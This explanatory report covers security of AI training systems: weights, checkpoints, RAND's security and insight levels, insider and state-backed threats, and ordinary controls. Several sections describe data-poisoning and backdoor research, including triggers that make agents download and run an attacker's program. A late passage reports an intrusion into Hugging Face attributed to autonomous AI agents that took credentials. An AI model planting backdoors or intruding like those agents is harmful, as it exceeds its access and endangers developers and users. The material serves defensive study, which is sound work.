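# Access to AI training systems: secrecy, isolation, insiders, state-backed attackers and removable media

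## What a training system contains and who might attack it

A training system consists of the data, code, large computer cluster, user accounts and staff laptops that an AI developer uses to produce a model. Its main product is a set of numbers called weights, which the model learns during training. Anyone who has the weights and knows the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers) can run the model. Developers therefore keep their methods secret, limit each account's permissions, and disconnect some machines wholly or partly from the internet. None of these barriers stops everyone. Some employees need the protected files for their work, foreign intelligence services can spend years looking for a way in, and a portable disk can carry data to or from a machine that has no network connection.

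Commercial developers usually publish only outlines of their training systems. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, gives a fuller account. It describes how the team built six language models, the largest with about 379 billion weights. The team released its data, code and models, so it had little to keep secret, but the training system of a company that keeps its models private has much the same parts.

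### From raw data to finished weights

Training starts from a data store. The K2 Team's published training data comes to 21.6 terabytes and includes web pages, mathematical solutions and computer code. About 10 trillion of its tokens (word fragments) are synthetic, meaning AI models wrote them. Programs collect, filter and rewrite all this material before training, so a faulty or malicious change to one of those programs can alter the data even if nobody touches the data store directly.

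The programs sit in code repositories, which keep every version of a developer's code. The K2 Team released 17 of them, covering data preparation, training and evaluation. A company's repositories also contain many of its algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) adds the automated pipelines that build and test the software running the infrastructure. These pipelines have their own passwords and keys.

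A researcher submits a training run to a job scheduler, a program that decides which machines each job gets and when. The K2 Team uses Slurm, and OpenAI described using Kubernetes on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The job then runs on the accelerator cluster, a group of servers full of chips suited to the arithmetic of machine learning. Each K2 server has eight Nvidia H200 graphics processors (GPUs) and fast links to the other servers. During training, each chip holds only a slice of the largest model's weights and exchanges results with the other chips.

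About every 250 steps, the cluster saves a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights. Pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, took 450,000 steps for the largest K2 model, which implies around 1,800 checkpoints. The team eventually deletes most of them, usually keeping one for every 5,000 steps. A scheduled job also copies completed checkpoints to Amazon's cloud storage. According to *MoFa* (2025), a paper on the performance of large training runs, checkpoints made for restarting a run also contain the state of the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) and the seeds of the random number generators.

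Later stages of training add more machines. The K2 Team trained copies of its largest model by reinforcement learning. In this method, the model acts in an environment such as a search engine or a sandbox (a closed-off space for running programs), a checker scores the outcome, and training shifts the weights towards whatever succeeded. Some of these environments run code that the model wrote. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) classes such code with other untrusted software and requires stronger isolation for it, so the developer is also protecting its system from the model being trained.

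Evaluation machines load checkpoints to test the model at every stage, which puts copies of the weights in more places. Staff reach all of these parts from their laptops through cloud accounts, and an attacker who takes over an account can open whatever its owner can. The underlying equipment also needs protection. OpenAI's job advertisement *Principal Security Engineer* lists hardware, firmware, data centres and several cloud providers among one security team's responsibilities. When a developer rents its computers, some of the people who maintain them work for another company.

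| Part of the training system | Who normally needs access |
|---|---|
| Data store | Data engineers, who add and change files; training jobs, which only read them |
| Code repositories | Nearly all researchers and engineers, to read code and propose changes |
| Job scheduler | Researchers, to submit jobs; a few administrators, to change its settings |
| Accelerator cluster | The jobs themselves; cluster engineers; technicians who repair the hardware |
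| Checkpoints | The training job, which writes them; engineers supervising the run; evaluation programs |
| Evaluation machines | Evaluation and safety teams, who often need only the model's answers and not its weights |
| Staff laptops | The employee; the IT department |
| Cloud accounts | The person or program that owns each account; a few administrators with power over all of them |

The finished weights of the largest K2 model take up 758 gigabytes. A company would copy such a file to the servers that answer users, and sometimes send it to customers who run the model on their own machines.

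### Three ways to lose, and two kinds of attack

Security specialists usually classify harm by whether it affects confidentiality, integrity or availability, the three properties that NIST, the US standards institute, uses to define information security. Confidentiality means only authorised people can see or obtain the information. Integrity means nobody changes or destroys it improperly. Availability means the people who need it can reach and use it in time.

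An attacker can breach a training system's confidentiality by copying a checkpoint out of cloud storage, or its integrity by slipping altered documents into the data store so that the finished model misbehaves, an attack known as poisoning. Automatic checks on a training run may not detect poisoning. The K2 Team's monitor, for example, checks only the training loss (a measure of the model's prediction errors). It does this every 30 minutes and restarts the run from an earlier checkpoint if the loss jumps. A change to the data that left the loss in its normal range would not trigger a restart.

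Availability often fails, mostly by accident. The chips work in step, so a single broken GPU can halt a whole job. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an analysis of failures in large clusters, cites a run on 16,000 GPUs that was interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. The remedy is to save checkpoints frequently, so that the job can resume from the latest one. But every checkpoint is another copy of the model to guard, and a backup in a second location needs guarding there as well. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), its main study of the subject, the US research organisation RAND lists "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data" among the ways to steal a model.

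Theft breaches confidentiality but leaves the training system working as before, while tampering breaches integrity and doesn't require taking anything out of the building. To exfiltrate the weights (remove them without authorisation), a thief has to move hundreds of gigabytes out of the network, so a defender can watch for transfers of that size or cap the outgoing rate. Neither measure stops a tamperer, who needs permission to write files and may have to change only a few. A developer that discovers tampering can sometimes go back to a checkpoint from before the change, if it can work out when the change happened, but nobody can recall a stolen file.

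Theft and poisoning can overlap. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), includes a form of poisoning among the methods of theft. An attacker alters training data so that the deployed model reveals the developer's secrets when triggered.

### Why weights are the usual target

A model's weights are the product of everything its developer spent on it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. Those sums cover only part of what went into each model, which also drew on a huge collection of data and years of research. Training compute for leading models has grown about fivefold a year, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, so the newest weights took far more computation to produce.

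Running a trained model is cheap compared with training it. A thief who has the weights needs computers to run them. In 2024, RAND put the cost of running them at less than half a US cent per thousand tokens. The eight GPUs in one of the K2 team's servers have 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total, enough to hold the 758 gigabytes of the largest model. The thief also needs the architecture, which may be possible to infer from the structure of the weights.

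A stolen copy of a model also runs without the developer's safeguards. When a company serves a model from its own machines, it can screen requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. It can do none of this with a stolen copy, and whoever holds the copy can train it further, for example to remove its refusals.

RAND also concentrated on weights because they are easier to defend than the alternatives. Weights fill very large files, and most people who use a model at work never need to read those files. By contrast, an engineer can memorise an architecture, and much training data comes from public sources or commercial sellers. This is a reason to focus defences on weights, but it does not establish that thieves go for them first. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that some algorithmic insights are worth more than any single model, because a rival can use them in every model it builds afterwards.

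The best-known early losses of weights involved no reported break-in. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers and government organisations, and within weeks anyone could download it from the message board 4chan, according to Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (2023). In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral also appeared on 4chan. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that the model, though old and compressed, matched or beat the strongest model Mistral had openly released in most early tests. Both developers had already shared copies with outsiders, so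 the leaks are better evidence of the risks of sharing weights than of how secure either company's training system was.

### Attackers, flaws and gaps

The customer's employee in the Mistral case was an insider, meaning a person with legitimate access who misuses it, whether willingly, under pressure or by mistake. Contractors, cloud technicians and business partners can also be insiders, even if the developer doesn't employ them.

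The most dangerous outsiders are advanced persistent threats (APTs). These are skilled, well-funded and usually state-backed attackers who pursue one target for months or years. The definition in NIST's *Advanced persistent threats* stresses that they adapt to the defender's resistance and combine hacking with physical methods and deception. They often have zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker has not yet found or fixed. Installing updates promptly does not protect against these flaws.

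One response to attackers is an air gap, the absence of any network connection between a system and the outside world. People who work behind an air gap still have to bring in software and take out results, and they often use removable media, which are portable storage devices such as USB drives and external disks. These devices can also carry malicious software in or stolen files out.

### RAND's scales of attack and defence

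A developer that calls its training system secure needs to specify which attackers it is secure against. RAND's 2024 study defines two scales for this, and much of the later discussion of AI security uses them. Operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5, ranks attackers by their people, time, money and existing access. Security level, from SL1 to SL5, ranks defences, and each level should stop attackers at the OC level with the same number. The definitions below are the ones Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted in 2026.

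| | Attackers (OC) | Resources for one operation, at most roughly | Defence (SL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | Likely stops amateur attempts |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One capable professional, several weeks, $10,000 | Likely stops most moderate-effort or untargeted professional attacks |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or one insider with less money and skill but significant access | Likely stops criminal syndicates and insiders |
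| 4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions, in their standard operations | 100 people from several professions, a year, $10 million, plus the resources of a state | Likely stops most such operations |
| 5 | The most capable institutions, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion, plus access built up over decades | Can plausibly claim to stop most such operations |

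RAND words its definition less confidently for the highest security level, SL5. It expects an SL4 system to "likely" thwart most of its attackers, but requires only a plausible claim that an SL5 system would do so.

SL3 is the first level meant to withstand insiders. SL2 does not account for them, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. RAND put a disgruntled employee in the same class as a criminal syndicate because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, though it acknowledged that the specific measures only partly overlap. Each class of attacker also has all the abilities of the classes below it, so a state operation at OC4 may work through a recruited employee.

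To build the scales, RAND interviewed 32 experts (its conclusion gives the number as 31). Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, eight of them in information security. The others were six government specialists in national security, six prominent figures from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at leading developers, and two specialists in insider threats. From these interviews and published sources, RAND compiled 38 attack vectors, which are distinct ways of reaching or taking a protected asset. RAND included a vector if it found evidence of real-world use, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that had never become public.

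The 38 vectors fall into nine categories. Four concern ordinary computer intrusion: running unauthorised code, abusing passwords and other credentials, breaking the access-control system, and bypassing it. A fifth covers attacks specific to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its answers. The other four are unusual access to data or networks (including networks behind an air gap), physical entry, compromised suppliers, and human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and getting an agent hired. RAND warns that strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another; a developer with excellent software security, for example, can still lose its weights to a bribed employee.

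The experts then rated how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Each rating is for a single operation against an average technology company with only SL1 protection. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if it does not reach them. These ratings helped determine the security levels. As a rule, a safeguard against a vector belongs to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on that vector. Eight vectors scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so safeguards against them become necessary only at the top two levels.

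The ratings are pooled expert judgements, not measured success rates, so a score of 3 does not mean that three attacks in five succeed. Most experts commented on a minority of the vectors, some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, and RAND describes the published scores as a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion. A low score for one operation also does not imply safety over time, because many attackers may try. If ten independent attempts each had a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 65 per cent.

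The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and about attackers up to OC3, but they differed widely over physical entry, suppliers, human intelligence and the abilities of states. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough to stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The lower levels are therefore better supported than SL4 and SL5, the levels that matter against state-backed attackers.

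RAND limited its study to the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. It left out poisoning because it judged this unlikely to be part of a plan to steal weights, and it excluded the secrecy of code and training data as separate problems. Many of the same safeguards, such as strict control of accounts, would also hinder someone trying to tamper with training. But a developer could meet every SL3 requirement for its weights and still train its next model on data that someone had altered.

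## What secrecy protects and what outsiders can still influence

An attacker usually needs to know something about a training system's code and data before stealing or altering anything. Companies that keep their models private also conceal their data mixture (the proportions of web pages, code, mathematics and other material they train on), source code, training methods and cluster layout. Someone who takes over an employee's account may not know which of many repositories matters, where the checkpoints are, or which colleagues can open them. Finding out takes time, and searching gives the defender a chance to notice the intruder.

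This protection covers only the training system. Much training data comes from the public web, and researchers have shown that outsiders could plant hidden behaviour in a model by getting a small amount of text into that data.

### Which secrets a developer can keep

Weights are the easiest of these assets to keep secret, because a developer can hold them on a small number of servers. At level 2 and above on RAND's security scale for weights, developers keep them off laptops, which removes whole classes of attack on staff devices.

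Algorithmic insights are much harder to contain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues divide them into methods for building and training a model, methods for improving it afterwards, and methods for running it better or more cheaply. A thief could get the same training recipe by copying code, stealing an internal document or talking to someone who devised it. Some insights require tens of thousands of lines of code, while others fit in a few sentences. Experts in the study thought that an idea as compact as the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

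The other secrets fall in between. A data mixture can be a short list of sources and proportions, even though the data fills terabytes. Most researchers need to read at least some of the code, so many accounts and laptops give access to it. Cloud companies and equipment suppliers build and repair the cluster, so they know part of its layout.

Outsiders can also work out some secrets from the finished product. Rivals could easily see that reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, but a subtle training trick may leave no visible trace. A thief who has the weights can also learn some of the methods used to create them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore treat protecting insights as an addition to protecting weights.

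A stolen insight is worth little without the chips, data and engineers to turn it into a working model. The study's example of an insight with lasting value to a well-equipped rival is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer whose methods were a year out of date would need nearly three times as much computation to keep up.

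### RAND's five levels for insights

The insight study, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published in July 2026, lists 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories as the 2024 report. All 38 of the earlier vectors carry over. The six new ones are:

- watching or listening from outside a building
- planting recording devices inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- drawing secrets out of an employee in conversation
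- learning them from a former employee
- poisoning a model so that it gives them away

Several of these would be of little direct use to someone trying to steal model weights, because nobody can copy hundreds of gigabytes by looking at a screen.

Twenty experts contributed, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten in their own time. They were most concerned about attacks that work through people, and they rated several methods as feasible even for amateurs, such as tricking staff, using exposed passwords and exploiting former employees. Most were security specialists, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count only one expert in AI research and one in AI safety. The group was therefore better placed to judge how secrets leak than how much a precaution would slow research.

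The study defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, based on the same five classes of attacker as RAND's levels for weights. A developer can choose a different level for each, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights. The main protection is compartmentalisation, which means dividing secrets among separate groups so that no single person, account or computer gives access to all of them. As an example, the study describes an imaginary company where a data researcher needs to know how a secret training recipe depends on the data.

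| Level | How the company separates its secrets | What the researcher receives | What an attacker gains through her |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | It has no compartments | The full recipe, which any employee can open | The recipe and every other team's insights |
| ISL2 | Managers share secrets only with teams that need them | A summary from the team that owns the recipe | Her own team's material and the summary |
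| ISL3 | Each compartment has a codeword, an access list and its own confidentiality agreement | A summary with the techniques removed, sent through a logged channel | The same, with a risk that unusual requests raise an alarm |
| ISL4 | Each compartment has its own encryption keys | A summary that two people approve, with a hidden mark unique to her copy | Nothing from the other compartment's servers; the mark can identify the source of a leak |
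| ISL5 | Each top compartment has its own building, staff and suppliers | A summary that two people carry over on a controlled storage device | Only her own compartment; each of the others requires a separate operation |

Compartments limit how much an attacker can get from one break-in or one recruited employee, but they do not stop the people who devised the training recipe from passing it on.

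ISL3 already bans personal devices and external storage from AI research, and the higher levels are much more burdensome. At ISL4, the company runs sensitive work on networks with no outside connection, shields rooms against stray radio signals and bans AI coding assistants that run on outside computers. Staff report certain relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel and submit publications for review. They also take mandatory holidays, because whoever covers their job can notice irregularities. ISL5 forbids remote work on insights, requires government-style vetting and may require staff to live on site. It also bars anyone from working in two of the most sensitive compartments at once, although AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

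Secure buildings and vetting programmes can take years to set up, and a company may need government help with both. The experts generally agreed that strong security was needed and would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether a particular company's secrets were valuable enough to justify the disruption that the top security levels would cause.

### Whether security should depend on secrecy

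In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Engineers call this Kerckhoffs's principle and apply it well beyond ciphers. A key is easier to protect than a system's design because it is short, far fewer people need to know it, and its owner can replace it much faster after a leak.

For a training system, Kerckhoffs's principle means that the developer should assume attackers already know the cluster's layout and its security software, and should rely on keys, permissions and hardware that would still keep them out. The developer can keep weights and insights secret, since they correspond to the message that a cipher protects. But an insight has the same weakness as a secret design, because many people may know it and the developer cannot replace it after a leak.

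Secrecy can still be useful as an extra layer, because finding a way around an unfamiliar system takes an attacker more time and money. A lone professional with a few weeks to spend may give up, though a state-backed team with several years probably will not. Secrecy also lets a developer detect leaks. At ISL4, the developer plants false information among the real secrets, and if it appears elsewhere, the developer knows that someone has leaked it.

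But secrecy also prevents outsiders from looking for faults. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often text planted on websites would end up in training data. They had to use the public tools behind an open dataset, Dolma 3, and cautioned that the crawlers and filters of major AI companies might work differently. Because outside researchers cannot check, a weakness in a private data pipeline may last until its owner or an attacker finds it.

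Publishing a filter also carries a risk, because attackers can run it on their text before posting it. Graf and colleagues leave open how much this would help attackers. A developer can get some scrutiny without publishing anything. RAND's scheme includes whistleblower protection from ISL2 onward and independent tests of each compartment at ISL4. These arrangements involve far fewer people than publication would, and compartments leave fewer employees able to notice a problem elsewhere in the company.

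### The 250-document experiment

Anyone who can publish a web page might contribute to a model's training data. Earlier poisoning experiments usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of that data, such as 0.1 per cent. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, the attacker would have to plant 260 million tokens, and more for a larger model.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed number of poisoned documents would be enough to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, in models of different sizes. The team, from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Larger models generally received more data, at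 about 20 tokens per weight. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each dataset and ran every combination three times. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens, and was meant to make the model produce gibberish when a prompt contained the phrase.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training data. The team measured success by perplexity, which is high when a text is improbable. A rise of 50 meant the writing was noticeably damaged, and the trigger caused rises of more than 200. Without the trigger, the models wrote normally, so ordinary tests could miss the backdoor.

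One possible explanation is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the extra clean data. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

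The main experiment tested only a simple behaviour, producing gibberish. Anthropic noted in its account of the work that earlier researchers had found it harder to plant more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code, and that the pattern might not hold for larger models. The team did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. In a separate test with a backdoor that switched the model's language, further training on clean data gradually weakened the effect.

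The researchers also put the poisoned documents directly into the training data. A real attacker would first have to get them through collection and filtering, which Anthropic considers harder than writing enough of them. This was one of its reasons for publishing the result. Another was that attackers must choose their text first, so defenders who know about the danger can then inspect both the data and the finished model.

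### Getting planted text into the data

Graf and colleagues estimated the chance that a public comment on a website would reach a training dataset. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and found comments on 3.4 per cent of them. In saved copies of those pages, they replaced real comments with planted text and then processed the pages with the Dolma 3 tools. The planted text survived conversion to plain text in 71.9 per cent of cases, and 5.5 per cent of the pages that remained passed the filters. The overall chance for a randomly chosen page is the product of the three figures:

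0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 per cent

At this rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final dataset would have to try about 190,000 pages, which automated posting software could do. The true number could be much higher. Two hundred and fifty comments might not be enough, because the planted comments averaged about 38 words, while the poisoned documents in the 250-document experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. The simulation also did not include websites' defenses against automated posting.

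Some developers, such as the K2 Team, have used AI to rewrite web text before training. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed planted gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims. A developer that rewrote all its web data might therefore block the attack in the 250-document experiment but still train its model on propaganda.

### Whether planted behaviour survives later training

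Two studies from 2026 reached different results on the effects of post-training. In one, Graf and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion weights on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When this text made up 0.1 per cent of the training tokens, the largest model preferred the favoured company in 71.5 per cent of tests, compared with 52.5 per cent for a clean model. Fine-tuning on clean conversations cut the largest model's lead over the clean model from 19 percentage points to less than 3, but smaller models kept more of the bias.

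Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a backdoor became stronger in larger models. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, then used clean data to turn each into an agent that types commands on a computer. Documents planted in the pretraining data linked a trigger to a command that downloads and runs an attacker's program. In the most effective version, the trigger was an ordinary file path containing a company's name, and the documents presented its association with the command as routine technical information.

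The researchers gave each agent 32 attempts at each test prompt. The largest agent issued the malicious command at least once for 92.7 per cent of the prompts, and the smallest for 13.1 per cent. The poisoned agents performed about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks.

The two teams planted different things, which may explain the conflict. Clean conversations can weaken a general preference for one company, but they are unlikely to include an attacker's trigger, so they may leave the planted link intact. Hu and colleagues also counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in 32 attempts. That measure favors the attacker, though a widely used agent might well encounter the trigger many times.

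Their best result required far more poisoned text than the 250-document experiment. Poison made up 0.1 per cent of a 100-billion-token dataset, which implies about 500,000 documents. In a single training run with only 2,500 poisoned documents and a trigger made of rare characters, the 4-billion-weight agent issued the command for 1.4 per cent of prompts. The figure of 250 applies to a simple behaviour before post-training and may be far too low for a dangerous behaviour in a finished product.

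Secrecy would have done little to prevent this attack once the documents were in the training data. Hu and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew nothing about the model's architecture, the rest of its data or its later training. Documents that imitated conversations with an agent succeeded on only 3.2 per cent of prompts, perhaps partly because the attacker had to guess the developer's conversation format. The documents written as ordinary prose did not depend on that format.

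### Checking the data

Inspecting training data in separate batches can miss poisoning. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on those lists, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 similar lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, a copy fine-tuned on the combined set answered in German 72 per cent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael.

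Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists provided a contrast that let the model connect German with the name. A reviewer who tested only the first 5,000 lists would have found nothing wrong. Compartments could make this mistake more likely if each team checked only its own share of the data. These experiments involved fine-tuning, and developers usually choose fine-tuning data privately. An outsider would therefore need another way to add data, such as through a contractor who supplies examples.

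In *AI Data Security* (2025), the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand warn against assuming that web-scale datasets are clean. They advise organisations to check data before accepting it, record where it came from and sign it digitally. The signature makes later tampering detectable, but it does not protect against pages that were poisoned before the developer collected them.

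Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments from web pages or giving less weight to pages that accept anonymous posts. Hu and colleagues doubt that any developer can guarantee clean data and recommend checking an agent's commands before they run.

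## Ordinary security practice in machine-learning development

Checks on training data guard against outsiders who never enter the training system. AI developers keep intruders out of the system mostly with the same controls used by banks, hospitals and other organisations with valuable files. RAND built the lower levels of its scale for securing model weights largely from these controls. At SL1, it advises developers to buy existing security products because home-made ones are more likely to introduce new flaws than to fix known ones.

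### What each control does

RAND's SL1 includes multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a one-time code. An attacker with a convincing fake login page can still collect the password and the code and use them immediately. At SL2, staff therefore need a hardware security key to access weights. The key answers a cryptographic challenge tied to the real site's address, so a fake page at another address gets nothing it can use. Hardware keys do less for programs, because a training job that reads the data store overnight has no person to press a button. The job instead uses a stored password or token (a string of characters that works like a password), and anyone who copies the token can use it too.

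Under the principle of least privilege, each account gets only the permissions its work requires. For example, an evaluation program may be able to send questions to a model but not open its weights. Network segmentation applies a similar idea to machines by dividing the network into zones and restricting traffic between them. An attacker who takes over a laptop in the office zone cannot use it to connect directly to the accelerator cluster. Some developers go further and cut parts of the system off from outside networks.

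Encryption scrambles the weights so a stolen disk or an intercepted transfer is useless without the key. A key management system stores the keys apart from the data, releases them only to approved users and programs, and records each use. But ordinary training software needs the weights unscrambled in memory, so an intruder who controls the job can read them there. Confidential computing uses special hardware to protect that memory. RAND adds it only at SL4, and only if the technology is available.

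Patching fixes known software flaws, but it is awkward during a long training run because restarting one server to install an update can halt the whole job. A developer may be tempted to wait until the run ends, which leaves the flaw unpatched for weeks.

Logs record who did what, and they are often the only way to reconstruct a break-in. An intruder with administrator rights can delete them, so a tamper-resistant system immediately copies each entry to a separate store that the system's administrators cannot alter. RAND expects developers to log every sensitive action from SL2 onward but asks for hardware protection of the logs only at SL4.

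A software inventory lists the packages and versions installed on each machine. When someone discovers a malicious release, the security team can use the list to find the affected machines. In penetration testing, specialists try to break in with the developer's permission and report how they did it.

These measures accumulate. A developer at SL3 needs everything in the first two columns of the table below as well as the third.

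| Control | SL1 | Added at SL2 | Added at SL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Multifactor login; one managed account per person | Hardware keys for access to weights | Devices identify themselves before joining the network; sensitive actions may need several people's approval |
| Permissions | Least privilege | Weights kept only on servers, with copies tracked | Access to weights only through software that makes copying harder |
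| Network | Commercial security products | Encrypted traffic by default; separate guest network | Automatic enforcement of access rules across devices |
| Encryption | Best effort for weights | All keys in a key management system; encrypted disks | Separate devices for weights and related security data |
| Updates | Moderately frequent | Frequent | Very frequent |
| Logs | Record of access | Record of every sensitive action | Continuous review by people and software |
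| Outside software | Check of its reputation | Review of suppliers' security | Software inventory; suppliers as secure as the developer |
| Testing | Internal reviews | Outside reviews; rewards for reporting flaws | Continuous penetration tests; an elite outside team that can see the design and code |

SL3 also calls for two independent layers of security, because RAND assumes that attackers at this level may have an unexpected way past one of them.

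### Zero trust and the NIST standards

Companies once put most of their defences at the edge of the network and allowed most requests that came from inside it. An attacker who got into one machine could then move easily to others. Under zero trust, the system does not approve a request merely because it comes from inside the network. Each time a researcher tries to open a checkpoint from a laptop, the system checks the researcher's identity, the laptop's condition and the permissions on that checkpoint before granting access for a limited time.

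RAND measures zero trust on a four-stage scale from CISA, the US government's civilian cyber-security agency. SL1 corresponds to the "Traditional" stage, SL2 to "Initial", SL3 to "Advanced" and SL4 to "Optimal". "Traditional", the first stage, describes companies that still set most of their rules by hand, so a developer at SL1 can claim to meet this requirement without changing much.

Zero trust makes a stolen account less useful, but it cannot distinguish a thief from an employee if the thief has the employee's credentials, uses an approved device and asks for something the employee often requests. In that case, narrow permissions and monitoring have to limit the damage.

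From SL2, RAND also recommends that developers follow NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, which covers protecting code from unauthorised changes, reviewing and testing it, recording where its components came from, and fixing flaws after release. In 2024 NIST published a companion for AI models, SP 800-218A, which extends these practices to weights and training data. At SL3, RAND adds NIST's SP 800-171 or an equivalent. NIST wrote that standard to keep sensitive but unclassified government information confidential when contractors hold it, so it is better suited to protecting weights than to preventing poisoning.

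### Broad access, notebooks and files that run code

Least privilege works best when a manager can list in advance what an employee needs. A researcher investigating why a model makes a certain mistake may have to search the training data, compare dozens of checkpoints and run code written that morning. Waiting for permission at each step would slow the work, so a team has good reason to give its researchers broad access, at least to read files.

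Read-only access to a training system can be enough to steal the model, though many businesses regard such access as fairly safe because its holder cannot damage anything. Hawkins's *Becoming the trainer* describes attacks on machine-learning platforms by IBM's X-Force Red, a team that breaks into clients' systems to test their defences. In one attack, the team needed only read access to a client's machine-learning service and cloud storage to download the registered models with all their files.

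Researchers often work in notebooks, which are documents that combine text, code and results and let the user run the code a piece at a time, usually on a powerful remote machine. Notebooks are useful because they run whatever their owner types, which conflicts with the common practice of securing a server by letting it run only approved programs. People also tend to leave passwords in notebooks. In one of Hawkins's scenarios, a data scientist had left the password for the company's model-tracking server in a notebook as plain text, which gave the testers access to the stored models. The missing control was a secrets manager, which supplies passwords to programs so that nobody has to write them into the code.

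Another scenario began in a code repository. The training platform automatically fetched and ran the latest version of a project, so the testers could change one file and get their own code onto a training machine, where they found credentials for other systems. Requiring a colleague to review each change before it ran would have blocked this route. All of Hawkins's scenarios assume that the attacker already has some credentials, for example from phishing or a public code repository. They are good evidence of how far an intruder can get in a poorly divided training system, but weak evidence of how often outsiders get in.

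Model files can be dangerous to open. Python's pickle format, which much machine-learning software has used to save models, stores an object's data along with instructions for rebuilding it. A malicious file can include other instructions, which the computer carries out when it loads the file. Hawkins's team used stolen credentials with permission to change files in storage, replaced a client's model with an altered one, and gained control of the machine that loaded it. The client had not required a signature check before loading or used a safer file format. Newer formats such as safetensors hold only numbers and their labels, but a developer that switches to them still has to deal with its older files and with models from elsewhere.

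Datasets can also carry attacks. In July 2026 intruders entered part of the production system of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for the public. The attack began with a malicious dataset in the company's data-processing pipeline, according to *Hugging Face hit by AI agent intrusion in production* (Mitchell, 2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the whole attack to an autonomous system of AI agents, which gained access to some internal datasets and several of the company's service credentials. The company found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets. A developer that collects data from strangers should isolate the programs that open the data from valuable credentials, much as it would isolate untrusted code.

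### Shared clusters and stray copies

Accelerators are expensive, so many teams share a cluster to keep it busy. The cluster is built to run code its users submit, so an attacker who can submit a job may not need to exploit a software flaw.

Ray is an open-source framework that spreads machine-learning work across many computers. Its developers expected users to run it inside a trusted network, so by default it accepted jobs without a login. Many users left their clusters reachable from the internet anyway. In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been taking over such clusters for months, using the processors to mine cryptocurrency and gaining access to passwords and other credentials. The clusters lacked both a login for submitting jobs and network segmentation. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, disputed that the lack of a login was a flaw, because it had told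 users to isolate their clusters. Relying on isolation requires every user to set up the network correctly, a dependence that zero trust is meant to remove.

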